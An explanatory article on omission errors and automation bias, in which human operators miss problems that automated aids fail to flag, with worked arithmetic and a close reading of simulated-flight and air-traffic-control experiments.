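# Omission errors with automated aids: missing what the machine does not flag

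## What an omission error is and how it is measured

An omission error occurs when an automated aid fails to signal a problem and the person using it misses the problem too, although the evidence was available. For example, a spell-checker doesn't underline "role-out" because "role" and "out" are both dictionary words, so a writer who meant "roll-out" sees no underline and leaves the mistake in. The consequences can be far more serious in a cockpit. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot on autopilot who fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter plainly disagrees with the flight plan.

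An aid is any device or program that checks for problems and signals them to a person. An alert is any signal the aid gives, such as a message, an underline or a mark on an X-ray. The operator is the person, such as a pilot, prescriber, radiologist or writer, who uses the aid and remains responsible for the outcome.

### Two misses, four situations

The spell-checker's failure to mark "role-out" is an aid miss, which engineers call a false negative. It does no harm if the writer rereads the sentence and fixes the word. The writer's failure to fix the word is also a miss, but people make that kind of miss without a spell-checker too. An omission error occurs only when both misses happen and the operator could have found the problem without the aid.

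In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) count false negatives and false positives separately for the tool alone and for the tool and user together. The two sets of results can differ widely. Gadala's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias* (2017), cites a study in which a program correctly marked 89.5% of polyps, while the people using it found 51% on average. An aid's sensitivity (the share of real problems that it flags) is a poor guide to how many problems the tool and user will catch together.

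A problem is either present or absent, and the aid either gives an alert or stays silent, which makes four situations:

| | The aid gives an alert | The aid is silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Problem present** | Correct alert. The operator may still fail to respond. | Aid miss. If the operator does not respond either, this is an omission error. |
| **No problem** | False alert. If the operator acts on it, this is a commission error. | Correct silence. The operator may still act without cause. |

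The table slightly oversimplifies. A commission error is following a wrong alert or recommendation, and a recommendation can be wrong during a real emergency. In an early simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, one engine was on fire and a faulty automated checklist recommended shutting down the other one. The pilots who did so made a commission error. The top left cell also includes cases where an operator ignores a correct alert, perhaps because a long run of false alerts has caused confusion. Gadala counts this as an error due to the aid, although it is neither an omission nor a commission error in the usual sense.

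Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which is acting because the aid gave an alert, from reliance, which is taking no action because the aid is silent. Meyer's example is a simplified cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can cause engine failure. A pilot complies by responding to the warning, and relies on it by doing nothing about ice because no warning has appeared. Neither is a fault in itself, and both are usually right when the aid is decent.

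Alberdi and colleagues link the two vocabularies by saying that undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance leads to omission errors. The match is imperfect, because in their account an operator relies on an aid only when its silence is the reason the operator does nothing. A writer who has always believed that "role-out" is the correct spelling would leave the word in even without a spell-checker. This error involves no reliance, but the printed page looks the same as it would if the writer had relied on the spell-checker.

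### Automation bias, complacency and the matter of cause

The terms come from Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues. Mosier and Skitka were psychologists who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1990s. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), the group used the terms "automation omission errors" and "automation commission errors", and called the tendency behind both "automation bias". They had found signs of this bias in pilots' own reports, simulator studies with pilots and laboratory tasks with students. In *Automation Bias* (1998), they defined it as omission and commission errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, the operator uses the aid's output, or the absence of an alert, as a mental shortcut instead of searching for information themselves.

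Automation complacency, a related idea, is poorer detection of malfunctions when a system is automated than when people run it by hand. It usually arises when an operator with several jobs at once hands one to a machine and then checks on the machine too little. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, whereas automation bias occurs when people make decisions with an imperfect aid.

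Complacency and automation bias overlap in the omission error. When a monitoring aid fails to flag a problem, the aid has malfunctioned, so an operator who overlooks the failure has shown complacency by one definition and automation bias by the other. Some researchers, such as Weiss, de Groot and Craiger (1998) in *Presenting Programmable Task Battery for Research Into Automation Bias/Automation Induced Complacency*, treated the terms as two names for one line of research. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

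Jovchevski and colleagues draw the distinction differently. Their "weak" automation bias is a failure to consult available evidence, which they grant resembles complacency. Their "strong" bias persists after the operator has attended to the contrary evidence. An omission error could be of either kind. A pilot might never check the altimeter, or might check it but trust the absence of an alarm more.

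Many of these definitions include a cause of the error. The 1998 definition includes the shortcut. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines automation bias as a tendency to "over-rely" on an automated system. Other definitions include the operator's failure to monitor properly. Even the original group's plainest definition, which Skitka applies to omission errors in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, is causal: people "fail to notice a problem because an automated aid fails to detect it". *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), in the trade magazine Aviation Today, drops the "because" and describes an omission error as a failure to respond to an event that the gauges show "when the automated aid said nothing".

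*When* is the better word for the definition because it describes an outcome that an observer can record. An observer can record that the aid gave no alert, the gauge was in the red and nobody pressed the button, but not whether the operator was lazy, overloaded, looking elsewhere, or sensibly relying on an aid that is nearly always right. If the definition includes poor monitoring, every omission error counts as evidence of poor monitoring, which settles the dispute about causes before anyone has gathered data.

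Alberdi and colleagues also object to the loaded labels on practical grounds. They argue that "complacency" is a value judgment on the operator, and that designers who accept it turn to training and exhortation, which do not address all the causes. Gadala calls it "simplistic and unfair" to define automation bias by one of its possible causes, and defines it instead as the errors that automation induces, whatever the mental cause. Skitka's own participants believed on average that the aid caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%. They underestimated the aid and still made omission errors, which is hard to reconcile with any definition that includes exaggerated faith in the machine.

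The outcome definition includes some people who were not at fault. How many depends on what counts as available evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues count information as available if someone with the expertise proper to the role could, with enough mental effort, recognise that it contradicts the aid. They exclude data that exist somewhere in the system but that design or workload puts out of practical reach. The same omission error may or may not be a case of automation bias for them, depending on the access the operator had. In a laboratory, experimenters can settle what evidence is available beforehand by telling participants that the gauges are always accurate, but after an accident people often argue about it.

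### Counting the misses that an aid caused

Under the outcome definition, a bare count of omission errors proves nothing about the aid. People miss things. Some of the problems on which an aid was silent would have slipped past the operator anyway, and the writer with the lifelong belief in "role-out" is one such case. To learn what the silence did, a researcher has to know how often people miss the same problems with no aid at all. The difference is the excess miss rate, in percentage points:

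excess miss rate = share of problems missed when the aid is silent − share of the same problems missed with no aid

Suppose a hospital tests a program that checks prescriptions. The test set contains 100 prescriptions with a dangerous mistake. The program flags 90 of them but not the other ten. Doctors using the program let four of those ten through, making four omission errors. A comparable group of doctors working without it lets through one of the same ten. The miss rates on these ten are 40% with the program and 10% without it. The excess miss rate is 30 percentage points, and the program accounts for three of the four errors.

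That still leaves open whether the hospital should buy it. Say that on the 90 flagged prescriptions the doctors with the program let two mistakes through, and the doctors without it fifteen. The totals are then six misses with the program and sixteen without. The program caused three misses and prevented thirteen. In general, if *s* is the aid's sensitivity, *e* the excess miss rate and *b* the fall in the miss rate on the problems that the aid flags, the overall miss rate changes by

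(1 − *s*) × *e* − *s* × *b*

which here is 3 − 13, or ten points fewer misses. A large excess miss rate can go with a very useful aid, provided that the aid is seldom silent when it matters. The formula works in the other direction too: a modest excess can swamp the benefit if the aid misses a lot, or if operators were already good at finding what it flags.

The "three" in the example is a net figure, which can hide opposite effects. Alberdi and colleagues found that a program for marking suspicious areas on mammograms reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by some readers on others. Earlier studies had found an average benefit or no effect. An excess miss rate near zero could mean that the aid's silence has no effect, or that it causes some operators to miss more and others to miss fewer by about the same amount.

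Everything depends on the unaided comparison, and the easiest way to spoil it is to compare different problems. Aids tend to miss the harder cases, and those are often harder for people too ("role-out" is less conspicuous than "rolll-out"). If a researcher sets the misses under silence against the unaided miss rate for problems of every kind, the aid takes the blame for the difficulty of the cases. Skitka avoided this by design. Eighty students worked through simulated flight tasks with 100 events, half of them with a monitoring aid and half without. The aid was silent on six events, and those six were the comparison. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average and students without it 0.18, which works out at about 41% against 3%, an excess miss rate of some 38 points. (Over all 100 events the group with the aid still did better.)

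Omission errors are easier than commission errors to compare between people with and without an aid, because the gauge goes into the red for both groups. Skitka points out that a commission error logically cannot happen without an aid to follow, so she could give no unaided rate for them. A rough comparison is sometimes possible. In the engine-fire study, as Jovchevski and colleagues report it, 75% of pilots with the faulty automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

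The control condition must present the same problems as the aided condition, and just as often. It must also match the aided condition in the operators' skill (most simply through random assignment), the evidence displayed, the time allowed and the other tasks competing for attention. Only the aid and its effects on people's habits should differ.

To use fewer participants, some experimenters ask the same person for a decision before and after the aid's output appears, and treat the first decision as unaided. Gadala argues instead for a separate group that never receives advice, because knowing that advice is coming may change how people decide. Alberdi and colleagues describe how this might happen in breast screening. A reader sees a moderately suspicious feature and would have recalled the patient if working alone, but waits to see the program's marks first. The first decision is then counted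 as an unaided miss even though the aid helped cause it, which raises the baseline miss rate and makes the excess miss rate too low.

The excess of misses with the aid over misses without it also depends on the scoring rule. Skitka counted any response to an event, right or wrong, as proof that the participant had noticed it, so only complete inaction was an omission error. A stricter rule would count wrong responses as misses too. This would add misses to both groups, and could raise or lower the excess depending on which group made more wrong responses. Suppose there are 50 events that the aid does not flag. With the aid, operators ignore 15 and respond wrongly to 5. Without it, they ignore 5 and respond wrongly to 10. Under the lenient rule, the miss rates are 30% and 10%, an excess of 20 points. Under the strict rule, they are 40% and 30%, an excess of 10 points.

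Both rules are valid. The lenient one suits a question about attention, since a writer who changes "role-out" to "roleout" has noticed something. The strict count matters more when a patient could be given a second wrong dose in place of the first.

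## Why an aid's silence can make people miss problems

In Skitka's experiment, the aid clearly caused most of the misses students made when it was silent, but researchers disagree about how. Skitka and Mosier thought that people with an aid become less vigilant and feel less responsible for finding problems. Parasuraman and Manzey attributed the misses to where people direct their attention. Moray, Wickens and Dixon argued that operators often have good reason not to search where an aid has found nothing. These explanations overlap, and more than one could apply to the same miss.

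### Less vigilance and less responsibility

People who share a task tend to put in less effort than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. One explanation is that responsibility is spread across the group, so each person assumes somebody else will do what they leave undone. Skitka and Mosier compared working with an aid to working in such a group. A pilot with a monitoring aid, for example, scans the gauges less often because watching them now seems to be partly the aid's job. Alberdi and colleagues report that Skitka's group interpreted its participants' errors, especially the omission errors, as complacency or reduced vigilance.

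The comparison helps to explain why Skitka's students stopped checking even though they underestimated how many events the aid caught. People can loaf without having a high opinion of their colleagues. A member of a tug-of-war team, for example, may pull less hard just because other people are pulling too.

Trust can still play a part. In Alberdi and colleagues' account, operators weigh their trust in the aid against their confidence in their own ability, and the balance varies from task to task. A radiologist who doubts her eye for one kind of abnormality may leave that kind to the aid and search carefully for everything else. Operators may also hand over responsibility to an aid they don't trust, merely because it is there. This is more likely when a case is hard to judge and they have no better source of information. Alberdi and colleagues found evidence of this among people reading mammograms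 with hard-to-detect cancers.

This explanation relies on people's feeling of responsibility, which researchers rarely observe directly. They infer it when someone misses a gauge, but several other explanations fit the miss just as well.

### Attention that goes elsewhere

A pilot can feel fully responsible for the altimeter and still not look at it, because the radio, the checklist and the weather also need attention. Earlier researchers had treated automation bias as a decision bias, an error in how people weigh evidence. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias also depends on how people use their attention, as complacency does. An operator with several tasks doesn't have enough attention for all of them. The automated task seems to need the least, so the operator gives it the least and overlooks signs of a problem the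 aid didn't flag.

In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which also affected decisions made in teams. If carelessness were the cause, a warning would probably help more. In their model, errors have no single cause but arise from interactions among characteristics of the person, the situation and the aid. For example, an error might become likely when a trusting pilot flies a busy approach with an aid that has worked perfectly for months.

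People can also look straight at something without taking it in, which is called "looking but not seeing". A writer thinking about the next paragraph, for example, can read "role-out" three times without noticing the misspelling. Similarly, a pilot may look at the altimeter but not register the reading, perhaps because the pilot expects it to be normal. An eye tracker would record this as a check, but the pilot never weighed the reading against the aid's silence. This error is easily confused with, but different from, what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, in which a person attends to the contrary evidence and sides with the aid anyway.

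Too little work may be as bad for attention as too much. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose Malleable Attentional Resources Theory, in which a person's attentional capacity shrinks when mental workload falls. If people miss problems because tasks compete for their attention, a pilot with little else to do on a quiet night flight should notice that the altimeter is drifting. Under Young and Stanton's theory, the pilot may miss it despite having plenty of time to look.

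*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* argues that researchers knew when complacency occurs and how to prevent it, but had no strong psychological theory of it. To address this, the paper offers a computer model of human performance. Connectionist models are networks of simple units that learn by strengthening or weakening the connections between them. Such a model can treat poor monitoring as something people learn from experience with a machine, without assuming that they are lazy or overconfident.

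### When not searching is reasonable

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency" itself. He and Inagaki wrote in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing signals when the real fault may be poor system design, according to *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. Wickens and Dixon also questioned complacency as an explanation. They argued, in Alberdi and colleagues' summary, that operators know the aid is imperfect but choose to depend on it to save mental effort for other tasks, particularly when busy.

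Some arithmetic shows why this could be sensible. Suppose a pharmacist is responsible for 10,000 prescriptions, 100 of which (1%) contain a mistake. An aid flags 90 of the 100 mistakes, but also gives false alerts on 5% of the 9,900 correct prescriptions, which is 495. It therefore flags 585 prescriptions and is silent on 9,415. Those 9,415 contain the remaining ten mistakes, a rate of about 0.11%, compared with 1% across all prescriptions. Searching an unflagged prescription is therefore only about a ninth as likely to find a mistake as searching a prescription was before the pharmacist had the aid.

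In general, if *p* is the share of items that have a problem, *s* is the aid's sensitivity and *f* is the share of problem-free items on which it gives a false alert, the chance that an unflagged item has a problem is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Whether to search the item anyway depends on the costs. Searching pays when

probability of a problem × chance that the search finds it × cost of a miss > cost of the search

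Suppose a search takes £1 of the pharmacist's time and finds 80% of mistakes, and a missed mistake costs £500 on average. Without the aid, searching a prescription is worth 0.01 × 0.8 × £500 = £4, so the pharmacist should search them all. With the aid, searching an unflagged prescription is worth only about 42p, less than the search costs, so the pharmacist should skip it. All ten unflagged mistakes then reach patients. Searching every prescription would have missed only two of those ten, so the excess miss rate is 80 percentage points, even though the pharmacist who relied on the aid was neither lazy nor overconfident.

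Reasonable reliance, meaning reliance that minimises total cost, can even increase the number of misses. If the pharmacist finds 80% of the mistakes on flagged prescriptions too, they miss 18 of those 90. Adding the 10 unflagged mistakes gives 28 misses with the aid, compared with 20 without it. The total cost still falls from £20,000 to £14,585, because the pharmacist makes 585 searches instead of 10,000. For the aid to reduce misses, its alerts would have to help the pharmacist find more than 80 of the 90 flagged mistakes.

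A better aid gives the operator even less reason to search. If it flagged 99 of the 100 mistakes, only one unflagged prescription in 9,406 would contain a mistake, and searching one would be worth about 4p. The pharmacist would be the only defence against that last mistake but would have almost no reason to look for it. Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about process plants, described a related irony, that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be.

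By the same rule, relying on the aid can be the wrong choice when a miss would cost far more than £500. Suppose a mistake with one drug is likely to be fatal, and we put the cost of missing it at £1 million. If mistakes are as common with this drug as with the others, checking an unflagged prescription for the drug is worth about £850. A pharmacist in the habit of skipping the check on all unflagged prescriptions will skip it here too.

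The aid can also get worse. If a software update cuts its sensitivity from 90% to 50%, the unflagged prescriptions contain 50 mistakes instead of 10. Searching each one is then worth just over £2, and the pharmacist should go back to searching them all. But a pharmacist who never looks at unflagged prescriptions won't find the extra mistakes, and may not learn that the aid has got worse until a patient falls ill.

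A low average can also hide a cluster of misses. Suppose all ten of the aid's misses are among 500 unflagged prescriptions for newborn babies. Then 2% of those 500 contain a mistake, twice the original rate for all prescriptions, and searching each one is worth £8. The pharmacist should search all 500 and none of the other 8,915.

Operators have to act on the risks as they perceive them. In a 2012 conference paper described by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones proposed talking about people's perception and tolerance of risk instead of "complacency". The pharmacist might not realise that the aid is bad at babies' prescriptions, and so underestimate the probability of a miss. Or the pharmacist might know this and accept the risk, which means treating a miss as less serious than the babies' parents would.

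Some evidence suggests that people adjust to an aid's weaknesses. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had participants fly simulated drones under a high workload. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were 60% reliable. Participants whose aid tended to miss problems took visual attention away from their ground surveillance task. Those whose aid tended to give false alerts were slower to turn their attention to the system after an alert. This would be expected if people rely less on an aid's silence when it often misses problems, and comply less readily with its alerts when many are false.

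People may not reduce their reliance on an unreliable aid enough. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* summarises earlier research in which people depended less on an aid as its reliability fell. But below a reliability of about 75%, they sometimes kept depending on it even when they would have performed better by ignoring it. This reliance was reasonable only if the effort they saved was worth the extra errors.

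To judge whether someone monitors too little, researchers need to know how much monitoring would be right. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to define this for a simulated flight with several tasks, one of them automated. Its model measures how efficiently participants divide their attention. In this simulation, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, which suggests they had not found the best strategy. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which the researchers considered inconsistent with complacency. Growing comfort with the machine would be expected to make monitoring worse.

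### A diagram with many causes

Alberdi and colleagues' 2009 paper has a cause-and-effect diagram with more than twenty nodes, all leading eventually to a higher miss rate for the operator. Where several arrows lead into a node, any one of those causes can be enough to produce the effect. Three behaviours lead directly to the extra misses: reduced search, explicit diagnostic misuse and a raised diagnostic threshold.

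Reduced search means that the operator doesn't look for every possible sign of a problem or doesn't examine all the evidence, like the pharmacist who skips unflagged prescriptions. Alberdi and colleagues call this kind of reasoning "normative reliance" because it fits a rational way of making decisions. They add that operators are especially likely to cut their search short when they don't even have time to examine every alert in detail.

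Explicit diagnostic misuse means giving the aid's output more weight in a decision than its designers intended. In the breast-screening system that Alberdi and colleagues studied, the program's marks were only supposed to draw the reader's attention. A reader who had already decided to recall a patient for more tests was not allowed to drop the recall after seeing the marks. The misuse is "explicit" because readers could recognise that they had broken this rule.

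Yet a reader who breaks it may be reasoning soundly. Suppose a reader puts the chance of cancer in a suspicious area at 20%, and the program has the same sensitivity and false alert rate as the pharmacist's aid. If the program is as good at cases like this as at any other, its silence should lower the reader's estimate to about 2.6%. But if it flags only 30% of cancers this faint, its silence should lower the estimate only to about 16%. A reader who knows only the program's average sensitivity will then be far too reassured.

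A raised diagnostic threshold is harder to spot. The operator sees the evidence but, without an alert, wants it to be stronger before acting. Alberdi and colleagues point out that this can be a reasonable response to a limit on the number of alarms. A screening programme that recalls too many healthy women may be unable to cope with those who have cancer.

Suppose a reader working alone recalls 50 women in every 1,000, eight of whom have cancer. The program's marks lead the reader to recall ten more women, two of whom have cancer. To stay at 50, the reader no longer recalls the ten women whose unmarked mammograms look least suspicious, one of whom has cancer. The reader now recalls nine women with cancer instead of eight, but one woman goes undiagnosed because of the program. The reader examined her mammogram as carefully as before and may not have noticed that the standard for a recall had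 changed.

Some of the routes in the diagram involve neither trust nor complacency. Making an aid more sensitive usually produces more false alerts, which operators have to deal with. Radiologists want to know why the program marked each spot. Pilots must treat every message from a traffic collision avoidance system, which warns of nearby aircraft, as genuine and urgent. This work adds to time pressure and mental overload, so operators may not finish searching the rest of the evidence. A radiologist who thinks the program is useless could still miss an unmarked tumour after spending too long on five false marks. Even an aid with few false alerts adds some work, because the operator has to examine its output.

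False alerts can also lead operators to miss problems that the aid has flagged. If a correct mark sits in a cluster of obviously false ones, the reader may decide that all the marks on the image are meaningless and ignore them. These misses are not omission errors, but Alberdi and colleagues include them in their diagram because they count any failure to respond that the aid helped to cause.

The diagram is useful in practice because a designer who addresses one cause of missed problems may leave the main cause in place. Suppose a hospital tells readers to record a provisional decision before they see the program's marks, to keep them from searching less thoroughly. Recording the decision takes time, so it could make time pressure worse, and it may not help readers who search thoroughly but have raised their threshold for reporting a problem.

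As a theory, though, the diagram is hard to test. It doesn't show how strong each cause is, and some of its arrows allow an effect to go in either direction, so almost any pattern of errors would be consistent with it. Alberdi and colleagues call its three main behaviours conjectures and say it is probably incomplete.

### Silence as reassurance

In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) propose the term "AI Omission Trust" for a tendency clinicians may have to treat a medical AI system's silence, or a low-risk score, as positive evidence that the patient is safe, regardless of what they know about how often the system misses problems.

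The proposal combines three older ideas. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, implies that the more people trust a detector, the more its silence should reassure them. Research on cognitive closure, the desire to settle a question and stop thinking about it, suggests that a clinician short of time will take a clear result as a reason to stop searching. The third idea is that people attribute errors of action and inaction differently. Karraz and Shahin argue that this makes the harm hard to trace, because the records show only that a clinician missed a diagnosis.

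One example is a program that detects 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. When the program flags something, the radiologist has to record an independent opinion before seeing what it found. When it misses a nodule and reports "no findings", no such rule applies, so the radiologist looks less carefully and misses the nodule too.

This is partly the pharmacist's calculation again, since it is reasonable to find a good detector's silence reassuring. AI Omission Trust would be an error because, by definition, the reassurance doesn't depend on how often the system misses problems.

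The idea is also less new than Karraz and Shahin suggest. They distinguish it from automation bias, which they limit to cases where the AI makes an active recommendation, but Mosier and Skitka's original definition of automation bias already covered omission errors. Karraz and Shahin compare their term with five related concepts but omit Meyer's concept of reliance, which is probably the closest.

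They also claim that requiring an independent opinion cannot help when the AI is silent, because no recommendation triggers the requirement. But a hospital could require the radiologist's opinion on every X-ray before showing any AI result, clear or not. If it also stored the "no findings" results, it would have a record of the AI's part in the error.

AI Omission Trust is a proposed construct that has not yet been measured. Karraz and Shahin developed it from a review of 52 core publications and collected no data from clinicians or patients. They say researchers still need to work out how to measure it and whether it differs in practice from automation bias, alert fatigue and misplaced trust in general.

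### Where the explanations make different predictions

Two obvious experiments would not settle the matter. A researcher could make operators answer personally for every miss. Fewer misses would fit the theory that aids weaken responsibility, but being held to account also raises the cost of a miss to the operator, so reasonable reliance leads to the same prediction. Or the researcher could take away the operators' other tasks. This would free up attention, but it would also make searching cheaper. The predictions in this table do more to separate the explanations:

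| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Less responsibility | Operators miss more problems when an aid is present, even if they know that it is useless and it gives them no output to deal with. |
| Misdirected attention | Operators sometimes look straight at the evidence and cannot report it afterwards. |
| Shrinking attentional capacity | Misses increase when the total workload is very low, although operators have plenty of time to search. |
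| Reasonable reliance | With workload unchanged, operators search more after learning that the aid has become less sensitive or that a miss costs more, and they search most where the aid's misses cluster. |
| Raised threshold | Operators can describe the evidence afterwards but say that it was too weak to act on. Misses increase when the limit on alarms becomes stricter. |
| AI Omission Trust | Learning the aid's true miss rate makes little difference to how much operators search. |

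An experiment that records only misses can easily lose evidence in an operator's favour about what they saw and what they knew. As long as the aid stays the same, an operator who stopped searching for good reason behaves just like one who stopped out of habit. To tell them apart, a researcher could announce partway through that the aid has become less sensitive. An operator who had good reason to stop should then start searching again, while one who stopped out of habit may not.

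## Experiments in simulated flight and system monitoring

Simulated flight suits the study of omission errors because the experimenter can choose which events the aid will miss and present the same events to people without it. In one result so far, people with the aid missed these events far more often than people without it. In another, the difference was close to zero, and there are some clues about why the two results differ.

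### Eighty students and an aid that was silent six times

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA's Ames Research Center published their student experiment in 1999, and the final report to NASA describes it in detail. Eighty undergraduates sat one at a time in a cubicle with a joystick and a box of buttons. NASA's software divided the screen into four. At the top right, students used the joystick to keep a drifting circle centred on a symbol for their aircraft, a continuous task that needed the most constant attention. Below it, a pink square moved slowly across a map, and each time it reached a waypoint, marked by a red or blue triangle, the student pressed a matching button, as if radioing a position to the ground. Four gauges were at the bottom left. When one went into the red, the student pressed its button, but if three did so at once, the student pressed a reset button instead. An ignored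 gauge returned to normal after ten seconds.

The aid took up the last quarter of the screen, where it announced events and recommended a response. Half the students had it. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that everything else on the screen was always accurate. Three of these 40 students said afterwards that the aid was 100% reliable, although they also estimated that it had sometimes failed.

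Each student flew eight trials, about 67 minutes in all, with an event every 40 seconds on average. The aid was right about 88 of the 100 events. It was silent on six (two waypoints, two single gauges and two resets), and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The average numbers of correct responses were:

| Events | With the aid | Without it | Difference |
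|---|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.08 | 6.01 | −3.93 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The 6.01 is 83.68 minus the two figures above it, with the extra hundredth due to rounding. Students without the aid apparently lost nothing on the events where the aid misled the others, probably because they had no bad instruction to follow.

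The aid prevented about eleven mistakes per student and caused about six, of which roughly two were omission errors. Aviation Today's account of the published paper gave the miss rates on the silent events (41% with the aid, 3% without) but not the totals. Its readers could easily conclude, wrongly, that the students would have done better without the aid.

The same figures give a rough idea of how bad an aid would have to be before it did harm. Leave aside the wrong instructions. Each event that the aid flagged correctly gained 11.18 ÷ 88, or about 0.127 of a correct response, and each event on which it was silent lost 2.26 ÷ 6, or about 0.377. If the aid misses a share *m* of events, gains and losses cancel when

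0.127 × (1 − *m*) = 0.377 × *m*

which makes *m* about 25%. Students with an aid that missed more than a quarter of events would have been better off without it, provided that they relied on it as heavily as on one that missed 6%. They probably wouldn't have, since the people who flew simulated drones for Wickens and Dixon shifted their attention when their aid tended to miss problems.

The students with the aid also varied widely around their average of 2.44 misses. Skitka gives a pooled variance of 2.28 for the number of misses. The students without the aid missed so few events that most of this variation must come from those with it, whose standard deviation works out at about two. If they had all had the same 41% chance of missing each event, it would have been about 1.2. Some must therefore have missed most of the six events and others few or none, so the 41% average describes individual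 students poorly.

The students with the aid were not significantly better at the joystick task, although they should have been if people rely on an aid to save effort for other work. They also didn't find the experiment easier or report making less effort. The questions about effort were rather blunt, though. Students had to say whether they had tried to improve their tracking and respond faster on every trial, and they could honestly say yes while hardly glancing at the gauges.

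### Checking the arithmetic

The NASA report contains several mistakes. In the discussion, Skitka gives the accuracy of students with the aid on the six silent events as 65%. But they missed 2.44 of the six on average, which leaves 59% correct. This matches the table, where 83.03, 3.56 and 2.08 add up to exactly 88.67; the sum would be different if the middle figure were 65% of six. The 65% seems to come from the commission errors, since students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. The figures that Aviation Today took from the published paper are consistent with this explanation, with error rates of 65% for the wrong prompts and 41% for the silent events.

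A more worrying oddity is in the statistical test on the silent events. Skitka reports it with 62 degrees of freedom, which for two groups means 64 students, while her other tests imply 79. It would be a serious matter if 16 students had dropped out of the one comparison that the experiment was for. But the test statistic, an *F* of 44.32, can only come from the larger number. Recomputing it from the means and the variance gives about 44 with 79 students and about 36 with 64. The 62 is almost certainly a misprint. (The report also puts four waypoints in each of the eight trials, which would make 32, and then counts 22.)

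The slip that matters most for theory is about trust. Students estimated afterwards how often the aid had missed events and how often it had given wrong instructions, and Skitka correlated these estimates with the students' errors. She writes that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. She finds this hard to reconcile with two other results: students made more errors if they believed that the aid improved their accuracy, or that it relieved them of responsibility.

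The correlations in her table show the opposite. Omission errors correlate at −0.32 with the estimated share of events that the aid missed and at −0.35 with the estimated share of wrong instructions, though only the second correlation is statistically significant. Students who thought the aid failed more often therefore tended to make fewer errors. Unless the researchers reversed the scale without mentioning it, the sentence is wrong, the table is right and the contradiction disappears. The students as a group still underrated the aid, but those with a higher opinion of it tended to make more omission errors.

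This is weak evidence that trust causes omission errors, because the influence could run in the opposite direction. A student who watches the gauges will notice when the aid misses something, and will then correctly estimate that it is fallible. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load" responsibility also made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44), as the social loafing explanation predicts. But they answered after the session, when they already knew how much they had relied on the aid, so here too the influence could run the other way.

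The lenient scoring of the six silent events is a harder problem, because only the correct response counted on the 88 ordinary ones. Students without the aid failed 3% of the silent events and 18% of the ordinary ones, a suspiciously large gap given that all the events looked alike to them. Part of the gap may come from the mix of events, since single gauges made up more than half of the 100 events but only a third of the six silent ones. The rest could be wrong button presses, which counted as failures only on the ordinary events.

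On a pessimistic assumption, a strict rule would have raised the failure rate without the aid to 18% on the silent events too, and left the rate with the aid at 41%. The excess would then fall from 38 percentage points to about 22, which is still far too large to attribute to the scoring.

A follow-up from the same laboratory, using the same software, again found omission errors, though at a lower rate. Students working alone or in pairs, all with the aid, missed an average of 1.85 of the six events the aid did not flag, or 31%. Because the study had no unaided group, it cannot show how many of these misses the aid caused.

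### A radar screen on which the aid hardly mattered

Ten years before the student experiment appeared in print, the US Federal Aviation Administration published one with nearly the same design and a very different result. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, put 40 paid university students at a console that closely resembled a controller's radar. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, each with a label showing its altitude and speed. Over two hours, the students watched for two kinds of event. In the first, three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, which meant that its equipment had failed. In the second, two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude. The second was much harder to see because students had to compare numbers all over the screen, and they then had to judge whether the two aircraft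 would meet.

Half the students had an aid that announced pairs of aircraft at the same altitude. It announced 22 of the 24 pairs. The two it missed were both real conflicts, one about 15 minutes into the session and the other near the end. As in the later experiment, the researchers warned the students that the aid would miss a few.

Thackray and Touchstone expected students with the aid to be slower to find the two unannounced conflicts and to miss more of them, especially near the end. But the 20 students with the aid found 35 of 40 conflicts (two per student), and the 20 without it found 36, a difference in miss rate of 2.5 percentage points. All the misses came in the last half-hour, when five of the 20 students with the aid and four of the 20 without it missed the conflict. Both groups also reported the same loss of attention and the same increase in boredom over the session.

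With so few people, chance could easily hide an excess of 10 or even 15 points, but it is very unlikely to hide one of 38. Something about the two tasks must differ, and there are at least four possible explanations.

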